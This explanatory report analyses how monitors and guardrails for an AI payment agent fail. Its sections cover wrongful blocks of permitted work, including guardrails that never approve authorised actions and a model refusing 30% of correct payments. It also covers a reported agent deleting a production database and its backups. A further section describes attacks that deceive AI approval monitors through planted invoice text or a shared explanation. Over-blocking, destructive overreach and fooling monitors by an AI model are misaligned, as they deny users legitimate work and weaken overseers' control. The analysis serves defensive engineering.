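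Small samples add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's 17% amounts to about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In *Parallax* (2026), an agent guardrail blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 in its strictest. A guardrail that blocked nearly 6% of legitimate actions would still have about a one in twenty chance of blocking none in a sample of 50. At that rate, the company would have almost 600 wrongful blocks a month, costing about 119,000 euros.

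Not every block in a harmless episode is wrongful. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports results for two guardrails, each on 1,242 harmless episodes. Tool-Guard blocked something in 2.6% of the episodes, but these blocks were not errors, because the task had not authorised any of the blocked actions. Policy-Guard blocked something in 24.7%. In many cases, it held an authorised action until the agent completed a required step, such as getting the user's confirmation, and then let the action through. But in 101 episodes it never approved an authorised action, and 100 of those episodes failed.

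Those 100 failures are directly relevant to c2. Anthropic says a wrongful block in auto mode leads to a single retry, since the agent usually finds another way to do the job. In *TACT-Bench*, however, when Policy-Guard never approved an authorised action, the task nearly always failed too. Wrongful blocks can also greatly hinder groups of agents. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), an AI judge blocked between 17% and 54% of harmless work, depending on the type of task. On a set of programming problems it blocked 51%, which lowered the agents' accuracy by 24.4 percentage points.

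Some prominent results omit wrongful blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received a request to approve a dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that auto mode misses fewer dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts. But Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% can't substitute for the missing rate, because Anthropic has since made the classifier stricter about some actions.

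Wu and colleagues report wrongful blocks for their tasks with safe twins, but not for a larger set of 682 dangerous tasks. Agents completed 44.0% of these dangerous tasks without harm with auto mode, and 57.4% with no approval system. Wrongful blocks may explain part of the drop, as may correct blocks after which the agent gave up, but the figures don't separate the two.

A single score can also hide the balance between missed hazards and wrongful interventions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each guardrail in its main comparison an accuracy and an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were right. On one set of agent actions, Qwen3Guard had an accuracy of about 71% and an F1 score of zero. It caught none of the unsafe actions, so its accuracy came entirely from the safe ones. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard blocked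 none of their dangerous commands and none of the 102 safe twins.

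## How a safeguard can cause failure by being present

A monitor can classify every payment correctly and still cause a loss. It has to run on a computer, receive updates and open the same invoices as the agent, and any of these can disrupt the system it protects. Miss rates and false alarm rates don't measure this harm because they count only misclassified payments.

### Routes from a safeguard to a loss

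The company's monitor could harm the invoice agent in at least six ways:

| What the monitor uses or has | How it could lead to a loss |
|---|---|
| Memory, computing power or network capacity that it shares with the agent | Checking a very long invoice uses up the server's memory, the agent crashes, and payments stop |
| High privileges | A bug in a monitor that runs inside the operating system crashes the whole server |
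| Time | At the end of the month, payments queue for checking and miss their due dates |
| An update channel | A faulty update crashes the monitor on every server at once, and payments stop |
| Stored credentials | A thief copies the bank password that the monitor uses to hold payments, and sends money with it |
| Untrusted input | A malformed attachment crashes the monitor, or text hidden in an invoice leads an AI monitor to misuse its access |

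Pre-release software tests at Meta caused failures in two of these ways. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that replay recorded user requests to a new version of a program. The new version has no real users, but it calls some services that real users depend on. In one case, the replayed requests kept triggering an old timing fault in a shared service, which ordinary traffic had rarely reached, and the service's servers crashed and restarted. In another, the new version sent incorrectly shaped data to a prediction service, and the affected servers could not answer any requests until they restarted.

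The tests were meant to catch faults before release, but they spread faults to the live service. Even a small test can do this if one malformed request is enough to disable a server, because the damage then depends on how many servers receive one.

When a system and its backups share credentials, one mistake can destroy both. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recounts a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials opened both the database and the backup store. The story is self-reported, but any company can check for the same defect. Jarmak's rule is that no credential the agent can reach should allow it to delete or rewrite a backup. The same reasoning applies to the invoice monitor, which needs permission to read and hold payments but not to send them.

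### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that watches computers for attacks and can block them. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Falcon on Windows, and computers that received them began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

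CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the rules in use and the rules in the tests all accepted anything in the last field. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value from beyond the end of the list in memory and crashed.

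In an ordinary program, such an error would usually close only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike had a good reason to put it there. The kernel access that let one bad rule crash the machine also lets Falcon monitor activity across the whole system and block malicious programs, including some that start before ordinary software does.

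CrowdStrike's second safeguard, a validator that checked new rules before release, passed the faulty rule because it also expected 21 values. Microsoft's certification programme tests each release of Falcon only with the rules that exist at the time, so it could not cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of values, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, and required a test of every new rule. It also began to release rules in stages and gave customers control over when and where they receive them. The staged release is probably the most valuable change, since it limits the damage from defects that nobody has thought of. But computers that receive the rules later wait longer for protection against a new attack, so staging reduces crashes at the expense of missing some attacks.

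### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In late 2025, two of its protective components caused large outages within three weeks of each other.

The first was Bot Management, which scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Website owners use the scores to decide which requests to block. The scoring model reads a file listing the features it uses, and Cloudflare sends a new version across its network every few minutes to keep up with attackers.

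*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which made the query that builds the model's feature file return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200 to control memory use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code could not handle the error. Visitors whose requests went through the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests on to websites, got error pages.

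Most core traffic stopped flowing in what Prince calls Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The main disruption lasted about three hours by his timeline, but two hours and ten minutes according to *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan. Two other safeguards made things worse. Debugging systems that add information to error reports used so much computing power that responses slowed. Turnstile, which checks that the user logging in is human, also failed, so many customers couldn't reach the control panel where they might have changed their settings.

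On 5 December, the component was Cloudflare's firewall, which inspects the content of requests for attacks. To protect customers from attacks exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare began letting the firewall hold more of each request in memory. Cloudflare (2025) says it rolled out that change gradually. But an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that changes every server within seconds.

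Cloudflare used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Nobody had used it on this kind of rule. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none, and returned an error to the visitor. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who were on the older proxy and used a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for years.

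The December case differs from the usual pattern because removing part of a safeguard triggered the failure. The older proxy had come to depend on results from a rule that existed only for testing. Premise 3, that adding a safeguard changes the system's dependencies, applies equally to removing one.

In both outages, a change spread across the network within seconds. Cloudflare began work on gradual rollouts after November but had not finished by December. It also found that its own security systems had blocked staff from tools they needed for repairs. By May 2026, Cloudflare had introduced gradual rollouts with automatic reversal for high-risk configuration changes, and backup access routes for 18 key services. More than 200 staff practised using the backup routes in a drill. An attacker might also get in through a backup route, so each one needs its own analysis.

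The repair programme caused an outage too. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe an automated task meant to replace the risky manual removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task's request left one value empty, and the server returned every customer's address blocks instead of only those due for removal. The task had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks by the time an engineer stopped it. The other three quarters or so stayed in place because Cloudflare applied the change step by step. Service was fully restored 6 hours and 7 minutes after the outage began.

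### Fail-open and fail-closed

When its monitor is down, a fail-open system lets actions through and a fail-closed system stops them. In November, Cloudflare's Bot Management was in effect fail-closed, because websites went down when the scoring failed. But this resulted from how the code handled an error, and Cloudflare later called such logic "incorrectly applied".

Suppose the invoice agent is available 99.9% of the time and its monitor 99.5%. If the monitor is fail-closed, payments can go out only when both are running:

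0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

In a 30-day month, downtime grows from about 43 minutes to about 4.3 hours. This calculation assumes that the agent and monitor fail independently, but that matters little here, because downtime would still be 3.6 hours if every agent outage fell within a monitor outage. A second fail-closed monitor with the same availability would raise downtime to about 7.9 hours if its outages were independent of the others.

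Fail-open avoids this downtime, but its cost depends on which payments arrive while the monitor is down. At 99.5% availability, the monitor is down for 3.6 hours a month. If payments are spread evenly, about 50 of the 10,000 arrive in that time, and at the usual error rate an average of 0.5 of them are wrong. Letting all 50 through therefore loses an average of 2,500 euros a month. Holding them would delay 49.5 correct payments. If each delay cost as much as a wrongful block, 200 euros, that would come to 9,900 euros a month, so fail-open is cheaper on these figures.

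But the monitor's outages may coincide with bad inputs. A badly forged invoice might crash the monitor, or an attacker might crash it deliberately and then send more forgeries. If 20 of the month's 100 wrong payments arrived during the outages, fail-open would lose 100,000 euros on them. Fail-closed would delay the 30 correct payments at a cost of 6,000 euros. The two policies break even at about two wrong payments during the outages:

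5,000 × w = 200 × (50 − w), so w ≈ 1.9

Here w is the number of wrong payments among the 50. A delay of a few hours probably costs less than 200 euros, which would lower the break-even point further. The company therefore can't choose between the policies from average availability alone. It also needs to know what causes the monitor's outages and whether the same events bring in bad invoices.

A third option is to keep the monitor running on old data. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale", and its systems now try it first when they receive a configuration they can't read. If no earlier version is available, the system fails open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare judged better for that product. For Bot Management it chose fail-open because it considered unscored traffic much better than downtime. That seems right for most websites. For the invoice monitor, using yesterday's supplier list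 would work for nearly every payment, but the monitor would wrongly block a payment to a supplier that changed banks this morning.

The default value a component returns when it fails matters as well as whether it fails open or closed. In November, Cloudflare's older proxy kept passing requests on, which looks like failing open, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. A component that fails open at its own boundary can therefore still cause wrongful interventions further along.

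Neither policy helps if the safeguard's failure also brings down the system. A rule such as "if Falcon stops, carry on without it" would have been useless in July 2024, because the computer that had to apply the rule had crashed. A fail-open policy works only if the monitor is separate enough that the rest of the system keeps running when the monitor fails.

### Checks that never ran

A monitor can also run and report success without checking anything. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) gives an example from a release gate, an automatic check that decides whether a new version of some software can be released. The software looked for abnormal conditions in sensor readings. Two of the gate's checks were meant to confirm that the software stayed silent when nothing was wrong, and eight others tested its consistency.

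One of the databases was not ready when the gate ran, so the checks that needed it returned errors. The gate ignored those checks and looked for violations only in the rest. It passed the build because it found none, although it had run neither of the two checks for false alarms and only six of the eight for consistency. This went on for about two weeks. The run took just 48 seconds, partly because of the missing checks, and that speed might have looked like efficiency.

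Jeon's repair compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and added a third result, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The next build failed because the same two consistency checks were missing. Outsiders can't inspect the private system, but the mechanism is easy to recognise elsewhere. If the supplier list fails to load, and the invoice monitor blocks payments only when it finds a mismatch with that list, it will find none and approve everything.

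Availability figures would not show this failure, because the monitor would still be responding. In two weeks, the agent proposes about 47 wrong payments, and a working monitor would stop 42 of them. Two weeks of empty approvals would therefore add about 210,000 euros to the company's losses.

Jarmak asks separately whether a check can tell good work from bad and whether it ran properly on the work in question. A passing result tends to blur these questions. A test suite can time out, a style checker can read an old copy of the code, and an AI judge can receive only part of a change. In each case the check may still produce a verdict, but that verdict isn't evidence about the work.

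Jarmak cites a study of automatic builds and tests in 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of the builds without changing the code, and about 68% of those gave a different result the second time. Developers presumably rerun the builds they already distrust, so the 68% figure can't be applied to all builds. More than half the projects had at least one build whose result changed when rerun.

The remedy is to keep a record of each check that lists the exact version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment in which the check ran. If the record can't show that the check ran on the intended version, the result is "indeterminate" and someone repeats the check. A pass for one version never counts for another, however small the difference. For the invoice agent, the bank connection should accept only a payment identical to the one the monitor approved. Otherwise, the agent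 could change the account number after the check. A human reviewer's approval can also go out of date if the work changes after the review.

Jarmak also wants every retry recorded. Suppose a faulty check passes bad work one time in ten by chance. If the attempts are independent, a system that retries up to twice after a failure and keeps any pass will accept the bad work about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). Without a record of the retries, the log would contain only the final pass.

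A broken check can also reject good work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports an experiment with AI-written tests in which the surrounding software called every test function without its inputs, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference version. Such failures tend to attract attention because they block good work. *Bounded Loops* (2026) similarly argues that people complain when an outdated check rejects good work, but don't notice when a check still runs and no longer constrains anything. The paper predicts that the unnoticed failures are more common, but it only proposes an experiment to test this.

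### Can a monitor merely watch?

Some engineers would answer that all this concerns safeguards with power over the system, and that a passive observer cannot interfere. That is true under fairly strict conditions:

- The monitor works from a copy of the data, and the system never waits for it.
- Making the copy and running the monitor take no memory, computing power or network capacity that the system needs.
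- The monitor has no credentials or privileges that could change the system.
- No other component depends on the monitor's output, so its crashes and errors cannot spread.
- People and AI agents behave as they would if the monitor were not there.

Any monitor that can block an action fails the first condition, because the action has to wait for the monitor's decision. Bot Management, the firewall and the invoice monitor all fail it for this reason. Falcon also fails the conditions on privileges and spreading crashes. Cloudflare's debugging systems came closer to meeting the conditions, since they only added information to error reports, but they shared computing power with the traffic and slowed it down.

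Separate equipment can meet some of the conditions. Where practical, Meta's engineers sent the replayed test requests to isolated copies of the shared services. Over 90 days, Nadgowda and colleagues counted more than 200,000 abnormal exits in the copies of one ranking service, none of which directly affected the servers handling real users. The copies used less than 1% of the capacity of the originals. Isolating everything was impractical because some services depended on huge stores of constantly changing data and others needed scarce AI chips.

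For those services, Meta used monitors that checked health metrics at intervals and cancelled a test after several bad readings in a row. These monitors have little control over the live service, but they also can't prevent immediate damage, such as a single malformed request disabling a server.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a safeguard is supposed to change what people do. A monitor protects the system only if someone acts on its alarms, and it then affects the system through that person. Most deployed monitors therefore probably fail at least one condition. The company could come close to meeting them all by sending copies of its payments to a separate machine that only raises alarms. That machine could crash without delaying any payments, but its alarm would come only after the 5,000 euros were gone.

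## When the checker and the checked fail together

A monitor that never disturbs the invoice agent can still fail to protect the company if it misses the errors this agent makes. The fourth premise, that separate analyses cannot express joint failures, rests on this possibility. Two components may fail together because they depend on the same thing, or because some payments are hard for both to judge.

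### Common causes and the beta factor

A common cause failure occurs when two or more components fail from the same cause, such as a false entry in the shared supplier list. Two monitors can also share a cause of failure, which limits what the company gains by buying a second one.

Suppose the company buys a second monitor, and a payment goes out only if both monitors approve it. Each one misses 10% of the wrong payments. If their misses were independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the wrong payments would get past both monitors, which is one a month.

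Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model for redundant equipment, because it doesn't assume full independence. The model divides each component's failures into a share β, which comes from causes that affect all the components at once, and a remainder that occurs independently. If each monitor misses a share q of the wrong payments, then

P(both miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If 30% of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, this gives

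0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

About 3.5 wrong payments a month would get through, costing 17,450 euros instead of 5,000. Three of the 3.5 come from the shared cause, so more monitors of the same kind would hardly help. A third monitor would lower the joint miss rate only to about 3.03%, compared with 0.1% if the monitors failed independently.

The same floor appears in the IEC 61508 standard. Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* works through the standard's formula for two redundant channels, either of which is enough to keep the equipment safe. If repairs take no time and engineers never test for hidden faults, the formula reduces to

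dangerous failures per hour = (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

Here λ is the rate at which each channel develops dangerous undetected faults, and T is the equipment's lifetime. The first term covers an undetected fault in one channel followed by a separate fault in the other. Regular testing would shrink this term by finding undetected faults sooner, but it would not change the second term, which covers failures from a common cause.

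Common causes matter most when the individual components are reliable. With a 20-year lifetime and a β of 2%, they dominate once each channel has fewer than about one hidden fault per 10 million hours. With a β of 10%, the threshold is about six faults per 10 million hours.

A machine safety standard assumes the 2% figure for hardware, and nobody has established a comparable one for AI monitors. The 30% in the invoice example is invented. An analyst would have to examine the two monitors together to replace it with a real figure.

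### Failing together without a shared part

Two programs can fail together even if they share no code, data or equipment. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why by considering all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on input x, so a high θ(x) means that many programmers would get x wrong.

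If someone picks two of these programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, and by the definition of variance

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the right side would have only its first term. The other term is a variance, which can't be negative, so two randomly chosen programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

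Suppose one invoice in five is hard to check, perhaps because the supplier has recently changed banks. A monitor would miss 42% of errors on the hard invoices and 2% of errors on the rest. If a tester plants errors evenly across all invoices, the monitor misses 10% of them. Two such monitors would both miss

0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² ≈ 3.6%

This is almost the same as the beta-factor result, although here the monitors share no components. An analyst who looked only for shared components might therefore wrongly conclude that 1% was correct.

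The same reasoning applies to the agent and its monitor. Suppose the agent gets 4% of the hard invoices wrong and 0.25% of the easy ones, which still averages 1%. The chance that the agent makes an error and the monitor misses it is

0.2 × 0.04 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.0025 × 0.02 ≈ 0.34%

In that case, 34 wrong payments a month would get through instead of 10, and the loss would be 170,000 euros instead of 50,000. The vendor's 10% miss rate would be accurate for errors planted evenly across invoices, but this agent's errors are mostly on hard invoices, so the monitor would miss 34% of the errors.

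Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how misleading the independence assumption could be for programs that vote. They had no data, so they made up a plausible distribution of difficulty in which the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs made failure about a hundred times rarer, whereas it would have made failure more than a hundred thousand times rarer if the programs had failed independently. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would need 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

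Their result is an average over randomly chosen programs, so a particular pair can do better. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes a later extension of the theory, by Littlewood and Miller, in which two teams deliberately use different methods. What is hard for one program may then be easy for the other, and the pair can fail together less often than independence predicts. This would be a reason for the company to combine an AI monitor with a simple program that compares account numbers. But Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that anyone could be certain that a particular pair fails together this rarely.

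Engineers seeking a licence for a two-channel protection system put the channels' failure rates at no more than 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and multiplied these to claim 1 in a million for the pair. They argued that both rates were pessimistic enough to cover some dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo also criticise this common shortcut, because it uses pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about the pair without establishing how large either is.

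They propose that the assessor instead state a doubt d, the probability that the channels fail together more often than independence predicts. In the worst case, every failure of the better channel is also a failure of the other. If the channels fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and p₁ is the smaller, the assessor can claim a joint failure rate no better than

(1 − d)p₁p₂ + d p₁

If two monitors each miss 10%, an assessor who is 90% sure that they do no worse than independence would have to claim a joint miss rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. The remaining 10% doubt matters much more for more reliable components. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million under independence, but the same doubt raises the claimed rate to about 1 in 10,000. Observing 2,000 demands without a joint failure would lower that rate to about 2 in 100,000. Littlewood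 and Rushby start instead from the probability that a simple monitor has no faults.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for the same simplified anti-missile system, which had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases.

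Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 cases of joint failure, a tenth of the actual number.

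Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain them.

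The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and accepts the majority's answer. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed too casual a development process, and that the programs were too small and poorly tested. They said their own experiments had turned out differently.

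In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults, but two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their own programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. These points answer the claim of contrary results well. Their reply on scale is weaker, since their programs averaged about 550 lines and they mainly responded that the UCLA programs were small too.

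In a later, larger study at NASA, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) used 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers at four universities (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). The team included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. According to Littlewood and Povyakalo, separately developed versions failed dependently in this study too. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Michael Lyu had been another of the critics.

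The experiment still supports the narrow conclusion that separate development doesn't justify assuming independence, but it doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Knight and Leveson report in their reply that a single program failed on average in about 7 cases in 10,000, and a majority of three programs in about 4 in 100,000. The group of three was therefore roughly 17 times as reliable. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that a majority would have failed together in only about one case in a million, making the group more than 600 times as reliable as a single program.

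Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that the most critical systems need. Whether the assumption holds now matters to ordinary companies too. N-version programming was once too expensive for most uses, but AI models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

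### Monitors that survive the fault

Aviation rules address one kind of joint failure, in which the fault that makes a monitor necessary also disables it. Better Embedded System SW's *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014) quotes DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software. The standard requires, under "Independence of Function and Monitor", that the monitor and its protective mechanism not be "rendered inoperative by the same failure condition that causes the hazard". The aircraft smoke-removal system that a battery fault could disable would not meet this requirement.

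Better Embedded System SW applies the principle to a car's electronic throttle, where one chip calculates how far to open the throttle and a second checks that the command makes sense given the pedal positions. The monitor must run on separate hardware, because a fault that freezes the first chip would also freeze a monitor running on it. The monitor must also be able to reset the first chip without relying on that chip's software, because a frozen program can't respond to a reset request.

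The inputs also need to be evaluated for shared faults. A car may have two sensors on the accelerator pedal, but if both signals pass through one converter, a fault there can make both readings wrong but still plausible. The second sensor therefore adds much less protection than it would with its own converter.

For the invoice agent, the aviation rule would exclude a monitor that runs inside the agent's own program or that the agent can switch off. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a supplier list shared by the agent and the monitor, because a false entry wouldn't stop the monitor from running. A strict reader could call the monitor inoperative for the affected payment, but a designer who asked only whether the monitor keeps running would miss the problem.

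### Shared mistakes among language models

If the agent and the monitor both use large language models, they may make similar mistakes because their training text was similar. Several studies have measured how often models err together, mostly on questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was unsurprising in closely related pairs, but a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since two good models would often give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

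*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a user may not know in advance which model is best.

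*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But such events affect human forecasters too, so they can't easily explain why the models' errors were so much more correlated.

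Different measures of shared failure give different numbers for the same pair of monitors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the cases in which at least one is wrong. For the two invoice monitors with 30% of their misses in common, that measure would be 21%, and the ordinary correlation coefficient would be 0.28. To work out how many wrong payments get through, the company would need the miss rates as well as one of these three numbers.

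A monitor's task also differs from answering exam questions. The monitor is given a proposed payment and some evidence, and its accuracy and how closely its judgments match those of other monitors may depend more on that evidence than on the model.

### Twelve monitors on three sources

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on a task much like the invoice example. An agent proposes a payment, and a group of monitors decides whether to approve it. Each monitor reads only one of three sources of evidence: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal.

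Zanolini paired four small, openly available models with each of the three sources to make 12 monitors. Some test cases included an attacker who wanted the monitors to approve a fraudulent payment or block a correct one. After a pilot study, he wrote down his hypotheses and their pass/fail criteria, then ran 6,560 new test cases.

For each attack, he recorded which monitors it deceived on at least half of the payments. Monitors that read the same source approved the same frauds, whatever model they used, while monitors that read the other two sources almost never approved those frauds. A company that bought four different models and gave them all the same invoice would have gained very little protection against a false invoice.

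Wrongful blocks followed a different pattern, with the largest groups containing eight to ten of the 12 monitors and spanning all three sources. The monitors shared another input, an explanation the agent attached to each payment. When Zanolini hid this explanation, wrongful blocks under these attacks fell nearly to their ordinary level. The models also differed greatly in how easily an attacker could make them block a correct payment.

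Ordinary testing would not have revealed these groups. On payments without an attacker, the monitors shared too few errors to predict which of them would fail together under attack. Sharing a model was also nearly useless as a predictor, but reading the same source was a good one.

#### Counting sources instead of votes

Because mistaken approvals were confined to monitors reading the same source, Zanolini proposed letting a payment through only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. Under this rule, ten approvals based on the same invoice would not be enough, though two based on different sources could be.

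He compared the source rule with several ways of counting votes. A simple majority blocked 57% of correct payments. The best voting method, which gave more weight to the more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%, while the source rule blocked 0.9% and let through about the same share of frauds as that method, 0.1%. These rates include payments under attack, so a company would presumably see fewer wrongful blocks in normal use.

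Zanolini had also predicted that the 12 monitors would pass a stricter test, which required that some rule could stop every fraud and allow every correct payment under the worst attacks in the study. The monitors failed this test. One attack led ten of them to block correct payments, and the two that still approved them had both read the invoice.

If the rule accepts those two approvals, it will also accept a false invoice that the same two monitors would approve, but if it rejects them, it blocks a correct payment. No way of counting or weighting the verdicts can distinguish the two cases. In general, a rule can be right in both cases only if, for any group of monitors that can wrongly approve and any group that can wrongly block, at least one monitor is in neither group.

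The failure removes a guarantee but does not make the source rule useless. For each rule, the most damaging attack Zanolini found blocked 10% of correct payments under the source rule and 60% under the best vote.

Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, restored the condition. The engine is a conventional program that compares the payment's details with the company's supplier record and ignores all other text. In the attack that had caused the failure, it still approved the correct payments, so the approvals now came from two sources. With the engine included, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote blocked 5.8%. The engine would still be wrong if the supplier record were false.

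#### Larger models and the limits of the study

Zanolini also tested three closed frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, though he had not preregistered these tests. They were far harder to mislead into blocking correct payments, but when a source was false, they were wrong together. Opus and Astra gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons, and Argon differed in only one. Using a better model, or three from different companies, did not protect against a false record.

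The monitors differed more in another test, where the evidence looked tampered with. Opus refused 30% of correct payments, while Astra and Argon refused none. Some companies might want this caution, but if every monitor had to approve a payment, Opus's refusals alone would block those correct payments.

The study has one author and covers one artificial payment task. Its three sources were independent by design, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. If a clerk copies account numbers from invoices into the supplier record, a false invoice can corrupt both sources, and Zanolini would count them as one. He also concedes that if all three records were neat tables, three rule engines would be enough, without any AI monitors.

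### Misses and wrongful blocks need separate figures

Zanolini's results make it hard to describe a group of monitors with one correlation figure. Two monitors can approve frauds nearly independently because they read different sources, yet still block the same correct payments. The beta-factor model can represent this only if the analyst uses one β for misses and another for wrongful blocks.

The difference affects whether the company's second monitor is worth having. Each monitor wrongly blocks 2% of correct payments, and either one can stop a payment. With one monitor, the company loses 89,600 euros a month. With two, the loss depends on what they share:

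| Misses | Wrongful blocks | Monthly loss with two monitors (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 83,408 |
| 30% from a shared cause | Independent | 95,858 |
| Independent | 30% from a shared cause | 71,932 |
| 30% from a shared cause | 30% from a shared cause | 84,382 |

The extra monitor costs more than it saves in the second row but saves over 17,000 euros a month in the third. An analyst who knew only that the monitors' errors are 30% shared could not tell these two cases apart.

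Shared misses increase the company's losses here because they let wrong payments past both monitors. Shared wrongful blocks reduce losses, since two monitors that block the same correct payment cause one delay instead of two. Both effects depend on the rule for combining the verdicts, and they would reverse if the company stopped a payment only when both monitors objected.

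## Replicas, voters and changed topology

Under premise 3, earlier results on how often a component makes mistakes may no longer hold once the topology changes. This applies even to a replica, which looks like the least intrusive safeguard because the company already has those results for components of its kind.

Suppose the company replaces its monitor with two more copies of the invoice agent. Each invoice now branches out to all three agents, and each agent proposes a payment to a voter. Only the voter can reach the bank, and it sends whichever payment at least two agents agree on. The company's records of the original agent's errors contain no information about the branching or the voter.

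### Two-out-of-three voting

Let p be the probability that a replica gets a payment wrong. Assume for now that the replicas make errors independently and that the voter never fails. The system sends a wrong payment if exactly two replicas are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to pick the two wrong replicas, so

P(vote wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

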